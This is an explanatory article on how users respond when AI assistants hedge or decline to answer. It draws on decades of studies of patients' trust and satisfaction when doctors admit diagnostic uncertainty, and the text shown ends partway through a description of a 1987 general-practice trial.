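# How users respond when an AI assistant admits uncertainty, and what studies of doctors and patients can tell us

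## What does it mean for an AI assistant to admit uncertainty?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text how to continue a piece of writing plausibly. A plausible continuation can be false and still read as smoothly as a true one. Researchers call a false statement that an AI system presents as fact a *hallucination*. One remedy is for the assistant to admit uncertainty, either by attaching a warning to its answer or by declining to answer. But people may find such replies useless or stop trusting the assistant, and researchers have begun to measure these effects. Medical researchers began studying a similar problem decades earlier, because doctors are often unsure and have to decide what to tell the patient.

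### Four replies to one question

Suppose someone types, "I've had a headache every evening for two weeks. What is causing it?" An assistant might give any of these replies:

| Reply | Type |
|---|---|
| "These are tension headaches. They come from stress and will pass." | Confident answer |
| "I'm not sure, but these sound like tension headaches." | Hedge |
| "I'm unable to answer that question, as I couldn't find sufficient relevant information." | Abstention with a reason |
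| "I'm unable to answer that question." | Bare abstention |

A *hedge* is wording that marks an answer as uncertain while still giving it. *Abstention* means declining to answer because the system lacks the knowledge or the evidence. The wording of both abstentions comes from an experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Unlike either abstention, the hedge gives the reader a possible diagnosis. The confident reply may rest on good grounds or be a guess, and its wording doesn't show which.

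Researchers draw the line between hedging and abstaining in different places. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, treats abstention as a spectrum that includes expressions of uncertainty, and uses "partial abstention" for a reply that disclaims an answer and then gives one. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025), a set of test questions for language models, instructs the software that grades the replies to count "I am not sure" as an abstention. A published abstention rate can therefore include replies that a user would see as an answer with a caveat. Whether the user got an answer matters a good deal when the subject is how users react.

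### Not knowing and not being allowed

An assistant may also decline because a rule forbids the answer, regardless of what the system knows. "My guidelines don't allow me to diagnose medical conditions" is a *policy refusal*, but to a user it can look much like an abstention. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 matched sets of requests to distinguish the two. One template asks how to find somebody's phone number, which doesn't exist if the person is fictional and which the model should withhold if the person is real and the number is sensitive. Each set also contains two similarly worded requests that a model should answer. Son and colleagues kept a set only if all six of their models refused both the unanswerable and the forbidden request and answered the two harmless ones.

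Wen and colleagues give a formula in which different reasons for declining lead to the same reply. A system's designer scores three things from 0 to 1: how answerable the question is (*a*), how confident the model is in its answer (*c*), and how well the question and answer fit with human values (*h*). The system answers if all three are 1 and declines completely if any is 0. For scores in between, the designer chooses a rule, such as a weighted average or a cut-off, to set how much the system holds back. Wen and colleagues use the word "abstention" whether the system declines because *c* is 0 or because *h* is 0. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) separates these cases into "cannot" and "should not".

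The reason an assistant gives for not answering matters to the user. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts refusals by their justification: none, a lack of ability or knowledge, the provider's rules, or the wrongness of the request. Drawing on older research into how people excuse themselves, the paper notes that citing inability puts the blame on the speaker, citing a rule puts it on an outside authority, and objecting on ethical grounds puts it on the person who asked. A study of moralizing refusals is therefore poor evidence about "I don't know", because people who resent a lecture are not reacting to an admission of ignorance. A refusal with no justification leaves the headache sufferer to guess whether the assistant lacks the knowledge or has been told not to discuss medicine.

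### Chance in the world and gaps in knowledge

*Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from chance in the world, and no further information removes it. The standard example, which the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses, is a fair coin. No amount of training data lets a model do better than a 50% forecast of heads. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from gaps in the adviser's knowledge, and more information can shrink it. In the clinical examples in *Navigating Medicine's Uncertainties* (Frost, 2026), uncertainty about whether a particular heavy smoker will develop lung cancer is aleatoric, while uncertainty about whether the pathologist's diagnosis is correct is epistemic, since somebody can look at the sample again.

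The boundary shifts as science advances. Frost gives the example of a dangerous reaction to the drug allopurinol. Doctors once thought the reaction was random, but they now know that people with a certain gene variant have a nearly hundredfold higher risk of it.

Doctors express both kinds of uncertainty. *Communicating uncertainties when disclosing diagnostic test results for (Alzheimer's) dementia* (Visser, Pelt and colleagues, 2019) reports on 78 recorded consultations at eight Dutch memory clinics, which contained 115 expressions of doubt. About half concerned an unpredictable future, as when one clinician told a patient, "How this will develop and how fast, I don't know either. Nobody knows." Most of the rest concerned the limits of the available information, as when a brain scan was not enough to tell whether the shrinkage was normal for the patient's age.

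Saying "Nobody knows" may protect the speaker's reputation for skill. Frost recalls the sociologist Renée Fox's distinction between what an individual doctor has failed to master and what the whole profession does not know, and the difficulty of telling which is the case. Listeners have the same difficulty with "I don't know", which could mean that no answer exists yet or that a better adviser would have one, and only the second reflects badly on the adviser's skill.

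The source of the doubt also affects what an assistant should do next. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), an ambiguous request calls for a clarifying question, while a missing fact calls for a search or for deferring to someone else. The headache question could benefit from both. The assistant could simply ask whether the pain fades when the person leaves the house. The textbook division fits this case poorly because it treats ambiguity as irreducible, even though one more message may clear it up. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) argues that the two-way split is too simple for chatbots because it ignores the back-and-forth with the user.

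### What researchers measure

*Trust* is a person's belief that an adviser is reliable and well-meaning, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. *Reliance* is what the person does with the advice, such as agreeing with it or acting on it. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, describe trust as an attitude and reliance as a behavioral choice. *Satisfaction* is how pleased someone is with a reply or a consultation. *Perceived competence* is how skilled or knowledgeable the adviser seems. Medical studies add *adherence*, which is whether the patient follows the doctor's advice or treatment plan. Cox and Fritz (2022), in *What is in the toolkit (and what are the tools)?*, note that researchers can measure adherence by asking patients or, more objectively, by checking how often they fill a prescription.

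These outcomes can move in opposite directions. Suppose the evening headaches come from a faulty boiler that is leaking carbon monoxide. The person who got the confident answer may well be satisfied, think the assistant competent, take a painkiller and go back to sitting near the boiler. The person who got the hedged answer may be less satisfied and less impressed, and may ask a doctor for that reason. If the assistant had also advised seeing a doctor, this person would have followed the advice while thinking less of the assistant. If the headaches came from ordinary tension instead, the confident answer would have been fine and the hedged one would have led to an unnecessary appointment.

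We can't tell whether more reliance on an assistant is good without knowing whether its advice was right. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A study that reports only how many people followed an assistant's advice doesn't show whether their reliance was appropriate, which would be more useful to know.

Questionnaires do not always separate the other outcomes either. Nahar and colleagues asked participants to rate satisfaction and accuracy separately after each answer, so the two ratings could differ. At the end, participants also rated the whole system on 13 items covering warmth, competence, trust, usefulness and the intention to use it again. These ratings were so closely correlated that the researchers averaged them into a single score. People who found the system likable, for example, also tended to find it intelligent and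 reliable. A drop in such a score shows that people thought less of the system, but not whether they trusted it less.

### When confidence matches accuracy

*Calibration* is the match between how confident an adviser sounds and how often the adviser is right. If an assistant gives a hundred answers with 80% confidence and about eighty are correct, it is well calibrated at that level.

Wen and colleagues describe the usual way to turn calibration into abstention, which is to estimate the model's confidence in each answer and have it decline whenever the estimate falls below a threshold. As a hypothetical example, a well-calibrated assistant faces 100 questions, with 95% confidence on 60 of them and 50% confidence on the other 40. If it answers everything, it gets 77 right and 23 wrong. With a threshold of 70%, it gets 57 right and only 3 wrong, but it leaves 40 questions unanswered, including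 20 it would have answered correctly. If it instead answers those 40 with a warning, users get 20 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, and have to work out which are which.

All this depends on whether the assistant's expressions of uncertainty match the accuracy of its answers. Biswas and Lin stress that hedging is a way of speaking, distinct from calibration. If an assistant opened every reply with "I'm not sure", users couldn't tell from the hedge which answers to double-check. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, found that models can also abstain on questions they are able to answer, merely because an extra answer option was added. Common tests of AI models, by contrast, reward guessing, which encourages models to answer even when they are unsure.

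Doctors' confidence can be checked in the same way. *Defining and Measuring Diagnostic Uncertainty in Medicine* (Bhise, Rajan and colleagues, 2017) lists a 2005 study that compared doctors' confidence in their diagnoses with whether the diagnoses were correct.

### Why look to doctors?

Doctors, like AI assistants, give expert advice that the person asking cannot easily verify, and they routinely work without being sure. Bhise and colleagues cite estimates that at least 1 in 20 outpatients has a missed, delayed or wrong diagnosis each year. They found that none of the 123 articles they reviewed defined *diagnostic uncertainty*, and they proposed defining it, roughly, as a clinician's sense of being unable to explain accurately what is wrong with the patient. Under this definition, uncertainty is a state of mind that the doctor may or may not disclose.

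Many clinicians do tell patients when they are uncertain. In Visser and colleagues' recordings, clinicians expressed uncertainty in 73% of consultations, and patients or their caregivers prompted more than a third of those admissions with a question or remark. The 73% figure could be too high, because clinicians who are comfortable discussing uncertainty may have been more willing to be recorded. Researchers have studied patients' reactions to these admissions since at least 1988, the date of the earliest such study in Bhise and colleagues' table. That study used filmed consultations, a method researchers still use.

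### What filmed scenes and real conversations can show

In a *vignette study*, people judge a written or filmed scene instead of their own case. Cox, Hatfield and colleagues (2023) describe how they made one about diagnostic uncertainty in *Creating and administering video vignettes*. They filmed a doctor talking to the camera about a headache and about a change in bowel habit. Each had two versions, one frank about the doubt and one that said little about it, and they kept everything else as similar as they could. If viewers are randomly assigned to a version, researchers can attribute a difference in ratings to the difference between the scripts, which they can't do with recordings of ordinary consultations. However, the frank scripts were longer, and Cox and colleagues left them that way because explaining doubt takes time in real life. A viewer who prefers the frank doctor may partly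 be responding to a fuller explanation.

Vignettes also avoid ratings inflated by politeness. Real patients seldom give their own doctor low scores, so their ratings bunch near the top of the scale, where differences are hard to see. *The Validity of Using Analogue Patients in Practitioner–Patient Communication Research* (van Vliet, van der Wall and colleagues, 2012) pooled ratings from people who watched consultations on video and found an average of about 54 out of 100. Real patients' satisfaction averaged 80 in a separate analysis. The two groups mostly liked and disliked the same things, which is reassuring, but raw scores from the two designs aren't comparable.

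People who watch a vignette about a headache do not have the headache themselves. They cannot ask the doctor a follow-up question, the doctor cannot adapt to them, and the two have no shared history. They also report what they *would* do instead of acting on the advice. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* gives reasons to expect people's behavior to differ from such intentions, especially when the personal risk is high, as it often is in medicine. Experiments on AI can have the same weakness. Participants in Nahar and colleagues' study rated prepared answers to 18 questions that the researchers had chosen, so they had not come to the system with questions they needed answered.

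Observational studies record what people do in real exchanges, but those exchanges differ in many ways at once, which makes causes hard to identify. Cox and Fritz give the example of patients who take an active part in consultations and seem to have better health afterwards. Perhaps taking part helps, or perhaps sicker patients take less part. Counting how often users push back after an assistant hedges raises the same problem. If assistants hedge more on hard questions, and hard questions provoke more argument anyway, hedging will appear to cause pushback whether or not it does.

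Biswas and Lin took 489,283 pairs of an assistant's reply and the user's next message from real conversations, and classified whether the user accepted, checked or challenged the reply. "Accepting" means only that the user carried on without visibly questioning the reply, since the transcripts don't show private doubts or searches in another window. The data also leave out every reply that the user didn't answer, such as when a person reads "I'm unable to answer that question" and closes the page.

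## Do patients lose trust in a doctor who admits uncertainty?

On average, patients seem to lose little or no trust in a doctor who admits uncertainty, at least when the doctor also explains it. But the evidence is thin. Several of the studies measured satisfaction but not trust, and most could not separate the effect of the admission from the effect of the rest of the visit.

### Recordings and ratings from real visits

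Gordon, Joos and Byrne (2000), in *Physician expressions of uncertainty during patient encounters*, taped 216 patients' visits to 43 doctors at a general medicine clinic. The doctors voiced uncertainty in 71% of the visits, close to the 73% in Visser and colleagues' memory clinics. Patients who heard more uncertainty were more satisfied, but the doctors who voiced more of it also said more positive things, gave more information and did more to treat the patient as a partner. Once the researchers took this other talk into account, they found no separate link between uncertainty and satisfaction.

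Such a link can arise even when admitting doubt has no effect. Suppose warm doctors satisfy 90% of their patients and brusque doctors satisfy 60%, whatever they say about uncertainty. Each group sees 100 patients. The warm doctors voice doubt in 80 visits and the brusque ones in 40. Among the 120 patients who heard doubt, 96 are satisfied, or 80%. Among the 80 who didn't, 54 are satisfied, or about 68%. This 12-point difference comes entirely from the doctors' warmth, but it could be mistaken for an effect of voicing doubt.

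Statistical adjustment only partly solves this problem. It can't account for factors nobody measured, and it can also hide a real benefit of admitting uncertainty. If admitting doubt leads a doctor to explain more, and patients like the explanation, then adjusting for the explanation removes part of the admission's effect.

The patients differ as well. Gordon and colleagues found that doctors voiced more uncertainty to patients who had more education, wanted more information and asked more questions. Perhaps these patients like frank doctors more than other patients do.

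*Communicating uncertainty can lead to less decision satisfaction* (Politi, Clark and colleagues, 2011) reports a less encouraging result from 75 women at a breast clinic in Rhode Island. Each woman faced a decision with no clear best option, such as whether to have several small tumors removed or the whole breast. An observer scored how fully the surgeon discussed chance, the imprecision of risk estimates and the quality of the evidence. One to two weeks later, the women rated their satisfaction with the decision. Among the 46 who faced cancer treatment, those whose surgeons said more about the uncertainty were less likely to be highly satisfied. This link was weaker when the surgeon involved the woman more in the decision, and the researchers found no such link among the 29 women deciding about prevention. The link between discussing uncertainty and lower satisfaction was also stronger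 among women with more years of education.

Politi and colleagues did not measure trust, so their results don't show that the women trusted their surgeons less. A woman can be unhappy about having to choose a cancer treatment on weak evidence and still be grateful to the surgeon who told her how weak it was. The uncertainty was also about treatments rather than diagnoses. And the surgeons may have talked most about uncertainty when the options were worst, in which case those women would have been less satisfied anyway.

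*General Practice-led urgent care practice vs. emergency room* (2025) surveyed people with minor medical problems, 597 in an emergency room and 1,196 at an urgent care practice. Patients who still felt uncertain about their condition had 0.37 times the odds of being satisfied that other patients had in the emergency room, and 0.42 times at the urgent care practice. Their doctors may have admitted doubt, explained things badly or had no diagnosis to give. A case that is hard to diagnose may leave patients unhappy whatever the doctor says, just as a hard question may leave users unhappy whether or not the assistant hedges.

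### What the reviews found

A systematic review from 2017 found only four eligible studies, and their results conflicted. In an experiment from 1988, viewers were most satisfied with a filmed doctor who showed no uncertainty, which conflicts with what Gordon and colleagues found in their recordings. The review still recommended that doctors disclose uncertainty, and stressed that patients' reactions depend heavily on how doctors do so.

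One of the four studies doesn't address the question. *The impact of physicians' reactions to uncertainty on patients' decision satisfaction* (Politi, Clark and colleagues, 2011), which also had 75 women and five surgeons, measured how anxious uncertainty made the surgeons, not what they told anyone. Women with more anxious surgeons were more satisfied, but with only five surgeons, any other difference between the surgeons could be the reason. The 2017 review wrongly lists the study as showing that patients are more satisfied when doctors express uncertainty.

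In *Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care*, Dahm, Cattanach and colleagues (2022) searched more widely, included 19 studies, and also found mixed reactions. Patients generally responded well when the doctor admitted uncertainty with empathy, reassurance or an explanation of the reasoning, and they responded better to indirect expressions of doubt than to blunt ones.

Dahm and colleagues scored these 19 studies for quality, and the scores ranged from 19% to 88%. They excluded none for poor quality because there were so few studies. On average, the studies did especially badly at justifying their sample sizes. A high score doesn't make a study informative about trust either, because the top-scoring study was a questionnaire for doctors and included no patients.

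Dahm and colleagues' table lists only six of the 19 studies as reporting how admissions of uncertainty affected patients' experience of care, the category that includes trust and confidence in the doctor. One of those six was based on interviews with 18 pediatric clinicians, so its finding that honest admissions increase trust is the clinicians' impression of how families react.

The other five studies drew on ratings by patients, parents or people standing in for patients. Gordon and colleagues' study is among them. Two more compared wordings and found that blunt admissions such as "I don't know" do worse than gentler or less direct ones. The largest, by Epstein and colleagues (2007), surveyed 4,746 patients of 100 American doctors. Separately, the researchers recorded the same doctors with actors who posed as patients and worried aloud that they might have "something serious." Doctors who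 said they didn't know got no worse ratings for trust, knowledge or support. However, *Diagnostic uncertainty in primary care* (2021), another review, notes that "I don't know" was the least common reply in the recordings, so the study could easily have missed an effect.

The last of the five, by Cousin and colleagues (2013), combined an experiment on 120 people with recordings of 69 real patients and 36 Swiss family doctors. Voicing uncertainty was linked to lower satisfaction only when the doctor was a woman and the patient a man. The recordings are weak support for such a specific pattern, because splitting 69 patients into four groups by their own sex and the doctor's leaves an average of about 17 in each.

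Dahm and colleagues also point out that none of their 19 studies showed how patients feel about their care when a doctor keeps quiet about uncertainty. An unsure doctor has to choose between admitting it and keeping quiet, and without ratings of doctors who keep quiet, we can't tell whether those who admit uncertainty lose trust by comparison.

### A randomized comparison

Cox, Hatfield and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?*, using their filmed scenes about a headache and a change in bowel habit. They randomly assigned 111 members of the UK public to one of the two complaints, then showed each person both versions of that scene in random order. This crossover design let the researchers compare each person's two sets of ratings instead of comparing different people.

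In the franker video, the doctor called diagnoses "likely" or "unlikely" and named serious illnesses, including cancer, that seemed improbable. The other video left out the uncertainty. Participants rated the doctor and their own reactions from 0 to 10 after each video, and at the end they said which they preferred.

Of the 111 people, 71 (64%) preferred the franker doctor. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, was 55% to 73%. People who saw the franker video first chose it more often (40 of 56) than people who saw it second (31 of 55), but that difference could be due to chance. Neither a general dislike of uncertainty, measured by questionnaire, nor past experience of the complaint predicted which video people preferred.

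The ratings changed much less than the preferences might suggest:

| Rating, from 0 to 10 | Average change with the franker video | 99% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Worry | +1.14 | 0.42 to 1.85 |
| Perceived competence | +0.35 | −0.06 to 0.77 |
| Desire for more tests | +0.31 | −0.70 to 1.31 |
| Satisfaction | +0.21 | −0.35 to 0.78 |
| Trust | +0.17 | −0.30 to 0.65 |

Only the rise in worry was statistically clear. The franker video may still have affected trust, because the interval includes both a small loss and a somewhat larger gain. But the study counts against a big loss, since its data fit poorly with an average fall of more than about a third of a point, which would take someone's rating from 8 to 7.7. Cox and colleagues had planned the study to detect differences of a full point, and they ended up with more than twice as many people as they needed for that.

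The result for competence is stronger, because the interval includes almost no fall. Cox and colleagues used strict 99% intervals to avoid false alarms, since they were testing several outcomes. The more usual 95% interval would run from about 0.04 to 0.66, just above zero. This is weak evidence that the franker doctor seemed slightly *more* skilled.

The average change in trust can also be near zero when some viewers trust the franker doctor more and others trust him less. The participants' written comments suggest that something like this happened. One person said of the words that marked a small uncertainty, "That made me feel like he was being more honest." Another thought the offer of a further test if the headache patient came back showed a lack of confidence. Some people found the list of possible illnesses frightening, while others found it reassuring to hear that the doctor had considered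 cancer. A few said that the franker video worried them more but that they still preferred it.

The participants were not typical patients. About two thirds were 50 or older, two thirds were women, and 77% had been to university. They were recruited through social media and Healthwatch, which represents users of health services, so many probably had an interest in health care. The researchers found no difference in preference between graduates and non-graduates, but only 26 participants had no degree, so the study could easily have missed a gap of 20 percentage points. Its estimate for trust may be wrong for younger or less educated patients, and the confidence interval doesn't account for this kind of error.

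People may also have preferred the franker doctor partly because those scripts contained longer explanations, since the most common reason they gave was that they wanted to be better informed. The doctor in the videos had also examined the patient, had a good idea of what was likely and said what to do next, so we can conclude little from these results about a doctor who only says "I don't know".

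An earlier experiment also found that doctors can voice uncertainty without losing trust. In *Effects of communication about uncertainty and oncologist gender on the physician-patient relationship*, Blanch-Hartigan, van Eeden and colleagues (2019) showed former cancer patients in the Netherlands one of several videos of a cancer doctor. The videos varied in how much uncertainty the doctor expressed in words, how unsure the doctor looked and sounded, and whether the doctor was a man or a woman. Viewers trusted the doctor less, and were more inclined to seek a second opinion, when the doctor looked and sounded unsure. Neither the spoken uncertainty nor the doctor's gender changed their trust. This gives some reason to doubt the suggestion from the Swiss results that patients punish women in particular for admitting uncertainty.

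### What doctors fear and what patients report

Many doctors expect admissions of uncertainty to go badly. Cox, Hatfield and Fritz (2024), in *How and why do doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty*, gave 36 UK hospital doctors four written cases and asked what they would tell a typical patient. In one case, irritable bowel syndrome was the most likely diagnosis, but no test could confirm it. Half the doctors presented it as definite, and only one said outright that it might be wrong. In another case, a patient had a severe headache with no clear cause, and only a quarter of the doctors admitted that they couldn't explain it.

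When the interviewers asked why, some doctors said that patients might think them incompetent. One, who hadn't mentioned that a brain scan could have missed something, said, "You need to be confident, and that confidence goes on to your patients." Others worried about frightening patients or prompting them to demand needless tests. A few thought that staying silent could damage trust. One reasoned that if cancer turned up later, a patient who had discussed it with the doctor would know that the doctor had considered it, but a patient who hadn't would lose confidence.

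The video experiment supports doctors' fear of causing worry but not their fear of seeming incompetent. It leaves the fear about tests unresolved, because the interval includes both a clear fall and a clear rise in demand for them. Doctors may still be right to fear the bluntest admissions. Ogden and colleagues (2002) gave matching questionnaires to 66 British family doctors and 550 of their patients, and the patients thought statements such as "I don't know" more damaging to patients' confidence than the doctors did.

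Doctors once had similar fears about telling patients they were dying. According to *In Defence of Causing Patients to Worry* (2025), later studies found that patients with advanced illness prefer honesty about their outlook and see it as important for trust. The paper adds that researchers have studied doubt about a diagnosis much less, so the comparison with dying patients is suggestive at best.

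Hyde (2026), in *Patients might distrust honest doctors*, is more pessimistic, arguing that honesty about uncertainty often breeds distrust. The paper is a commentary with no new data, and much of it concerns the unreliability of published medical research rather than doubt about an individual patient's condition. A patient could accept that a headache is hard to explain and still be shaken to hear that the studies behind the treatment may be unreliable. Hyde recommends careful hedging and realistic expectations within a compassionate relationship, and doesn't suggest that doctors hide what they don't know.

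Admitting uncertainty may be harder at a first meeting. *Building Trust in a Newly Established Physician–Patient Relationship* (2026), a review of research on new doctors, reports that patients seem to see displayed confidence and a high level of knowledge as reasons to trust a doctor. In *'Adrift in a sea of just absolute unknowableness'* (2025), a study of people with several long-term illnesses, a palliative care professional said that "well we don't really know" is much harder to say within five minutes of meeting someone than to someone you already know. Most of the experiments show viewers a doctor they have never met, which should make the experiments a fairly tough test of frankness, but the viewers aren't ill and have nothing at stake.

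Patients also describe losing trust when doctors hide uncertainty. In focus groups for *What Should We Aim for when Addressing Uncertainty from Serious Illness?* (2026), one patient said, "I just wish people would come clean and say they're uncertain." Nobody had told her that, and she and her husband had started discussing end-of-life care because they didn't know how bad things were. A carer in another group said it mattered less whether the professional got everything right than whether the family felt the professional knew what they were doing. *Diagnostic uncertainty in primary care* describes patients with late cancer diagnoses whose family doctors had often given them a harmless explanation without mentioning any alternative.

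Such accounts show that a doctor's silence about doubt can do harm, but not how often it does. People who learn that they had cancer all along have an obvious reason to resent the earlier reassurance. For many others the harmless explanation was correct, and they may never have known that the doctor had any doubt. Hiding uncertainty mostly harms patients whose doctor turns out to be wrong, and the harm may take months to appear. Cox and colleagues' participants rated the doctor within minutes and never learned whether the diagnosis was right. An experiment like theirs can detect any immediate loss of trust when a doctor admits uncertainty, but not the trust that a confident doctor loses later by being wrong.

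## Does the doctor's wording matter, and do patients still follow the advice?

How a doctor expresses doubt seems to affect what patients think of the doctor, although the experiments disagree on some details. People tend to think less of a doctor who only says "I'm not sure" than of one who says what the problem probably is. Researchers know much less about whether patients then follow the advice, because most studies asked people what they would do and didn't record what they did.

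### One consultation, five versions

The experiment in which viewers preferred a doctor who showed no doubt also tested different ways of handling doubt. Johnson, Levenkron and colleagues (1988), in *Does Physician Uncertainty Affect Patient Satisfaction?*, showed videotapes to 304 patients who were waiting for appointments at a hospital clinic in Rochester, New York. Each patient saw one of five tapes, chosen at random, which were identical except for one minute. In all five, a woman with a heart murmur asks whether she needs antibiotics before dental work, and the doctor eventually prescribes them.

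In the first tape the doctor simply recommends the drug. In the second he leaves the room for a minute without saying why, as he might to check a book or ask a colleague, and recommends it when he returns. In the other three he admits that he isn't sure the patient needs it. In one of these he prescribes it anyway ("You have nothing to lose"), in another he looks the question up in a textbook in front of her, and in the last he looks it up on a computer. The viewers answered 19 questions about their satisfaction with him and one about how unsure he seemed, all on scales from 1 to 7.

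| What the doctor did | Average satisfaction | How unsure he seemed |
|---|---|---|
| Showed no doubt | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| Showed no doubt, but left the room | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Admitted doubt and prescribed anyway | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Admitted doubt and checked a textbook | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Admitted doubt and checked a computer | 5.0 | 4.1 |

A score of 5 meant that viewers agreed with favorable statements about the doctor, so even the textbook tape did fairly well. The tapes in which the doctor prescribed anyway or checked a textbook both scored clearly below the two in which the doctor showed no doubt. The tape in which the doctor checked a computer did not score clearly lower, though the data would also fit a loss of about half a point. Satisfaction varied widely among viewers of the same tape, and which tape they saw accounted for only 7% of the overall variation.

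The second tape suggests that patients are no less satisfied when a doctor leaves the room to check a book without telling them. When the doctor admits doubt and opens the book in front of them, satisfaction falls by 0.6 points. If satisfaction were all that mattered, doctors should hide their doubts. Johnson and colleagues still recommended openness, because patients have a right to know about the uncertainty and need to know about it to share in decisions.

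Viewers who thought the doctor more unsure were also less satisfied, with a correlation of −0.47 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 no relationship). But viewers may dislike unresolved doubt for more than the impression of ignorance it gives. The doctor with the computer seemed at least as unsure as the one who prescribed anyway, and viewers were no less satisfied with him. When the researchers adjusted for how unsure the doctor had seemed, the only remaining gap in satisfaction was between the plain recommendation and prescribing anyway. This interpretation is tentative because only 257 of the 304 viewers rated how unsure he seemed, and people who disliked him for some other reason may have called him unsure as well.

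Viewers who expected doctors to know the answer to every medical question liked the computer version more and the textbook version less. The study took place in 1986, when computers were a novelty in consulting rooms, so the computer may have done better because it looked like advanced equipment, while the book made the doctor look like a student. The gap may also be partly due to chance, since the researchers compared ten pairs of tapes without correcting for the number of comparisons. In every version, the doctor was sure of the diagnosis, and any doubt was about the treatment.

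### Saying "I don't know" and looking it up

Ogden and colleagues (2002) got a different answer about books. They gave British family doctors and their patients questionnaires asking how various signs of doubt would affect a patient's confidence in the doctor. Some signs were actions, such as using a book or computer, asking another family doctor or a nurse for advice, or referring the patient to a hospital. Others were phrases, which Bhise and colleagues list in their review, including "I do not know", "I have not come across this before", "I need to find out more" and "I think this might be…".

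Both groups thought that looking something up in a book or on a computer was harmless or even helpful, but they expected asking a nurse to damage confidence. Patients consistently viewed spoken doubt negatively. The patients who expected the most damage, whether the doubt was spoken or shown, tended to be younger, of lower social class and newer to their doctor.

Most doctors and patients picked phrases like "Let's see what happens" as the most damaging. Dahm and colleagues class that phrase as an indirect expression of doubt. It doesn't admit ignorance, but it gives the patient no explanation or plan, which could be why people dislike it.

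Differences in method may explain why the two studies seem to disagree. Ogden and colleagues' respondents judged items on a list, and they might feel differently about a doctor who opens a book if they watched it happen. In the American tapes, the doctor always said he was unsure before looking anything up, and never checked a book simply as a matter of routine, so the low score for the textbook could partly reflect the spoken admission.

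### Naming the likely causes

A 2018 experiment by Bhise and colleagues compared three ways a doctor might express uncertainty about a child's diagnosis. They recruited 71 parents in a large American city and randomly assigned each to one of three scenes. According to Dahm and colleagues, the child had had abdominal pain for three weeks. In one scene the doctor used *explicit* uncertainty, telling the parent that he or she was "not sure" of the diagnosis. In the other two the doctor used *implicit* uncertainty, either listing a broad range of conditions that could be causing the pain or saying which were "most likely".

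Parents who read the explicit version thought the doctor was less competent and had less trust and confidence in him or her. They also said they would be less likely to follow the instructions. Parents responded about equally well to the two implicit versions. But with roughly 24 parents in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences, so one implicit version may be better than the other.

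The study had no fourth scene with a fully confident doctor, so the results show which admission parents preferred, but not whether the implicit versions reduced trust compared with not mentioning uncertainty. The wording also gave parents information. A doctor who says "this could be A, B or C" gives the parent three things to ask about, and the parent may value those more than the softer phrasing.

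A more worrying possibility is that patients keep trusting doctors who express doubt implicitly because they don't notice the doubt. Dahm and colleagues describe a Dutch study of 82 recorded visits, in which words such as "maybe", "probably" and "I think" were not linked to patients' anxiety. The patients may have understood that the doctor was unsure and taken it calmly, or they may have heard "it's probably acid reflux" as "it's acid reflux". A parent who leaves convinced that the most likely diagnosis is the right one may wait too long to seek help when the child gets worse.

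Expressing doubt indirectly can also change how much patients say. Dahm and colleagues cite a study in which patients tended not to respond when the doctor offered a possible diagnosis, but gave their own view when the doctor asked about it tentatively. Asking might therefore bring out facts that help settle the diagnosis, as well as make the doubt easier to hear.

### Tone of voice and the doctor's gender

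Words may matter less than the manner in which a doctor says them. Johnson and colleagues suggested in 1988 that a calm, reassuring doctor might admit doubt without disappointing anyone, and the Dutch videos of cancer doctors later tested a similar idea. Blanch-Hartigan and colleagues found that when the doctor looked and sounded unsure, viewers trusted the doctor less and were more interested in a second opinion. Both effects were more than four times their standard errors (a measure of how much an estimate varies by chance), so luck is an unlikely explanation. Each effect arose partly because the viewers felt more uncertain themselves.

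Spoken doubt, which had not changed trust, had no detectable effect on interest in a second opinion either. This can be consistent with the parents' reactions to "not sure", because the Dutch researchers compared more spoken doubt with less, while Bhise and colleagues compared different ways of expressing it. Parents could easily prefer one way of expressing doubt to another even if the amount makes little difference.

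It is unclear whether patients judge uncertain female doctors more harshly than uncertain male doctors. In *When physician-expressed uncertainty leads to patient dissatisfaction* (2013), Cousin and colleagues predicted that they would, based on earlier evidence that patients hold female doctors to stricter standards. In real visits, they found that only male patients judged uncertain women more harshly, but in the experiment this effect was not limited to men. They defined doubt very broadly, counting "I don't know", "probably", "maybe" and even "If you feel better in a week…".

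Medical students showed roughly the opposite pattern. Blanch, Hall and colleagues (2009), in *Is it good to express uncertainty to a patient?*, counted expressions of doubt in 147 practice consultations between third-year students and actors playing patients. They showed some of the recordings to 244 people. The more often a student voiced doubt, the less viewers liked the student and the less satisfied they were. This link was stronger for male students, while voicing doubt was more strongly linked to seeming anxious for female students.

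The students weren't randomly assigned to sound uncertain, and those who did so most often may have been the least able. Viewers may also forgive an experienced doctor for doubts they wouldn't forgive in a beginner. One study found a penalty for women, another found a larger one for men, and the Dutch experiment found neither, so there is no good case for telling women in particular to hide their doubts.

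### A trial with real symptoms

Nearly all these experiments asked people to judge somebody else's consultation, but *General practice consultations* (1987) tested real ones. K. B. Thomas, a British family doctor, took 200 of his own patients who had symptoms but no abnormal physical signs and no definite diagnosis, and drew cards to decide how to talk to each. In the "positive" consultations, he gave a firm diagnosis and confidently told patients they would soon recover. In the "negative" ones, he said, "I cannot be certain what is the matter with you." He gave half of each group a treatment, and told those in the negative group that he wasn't sure it would work.

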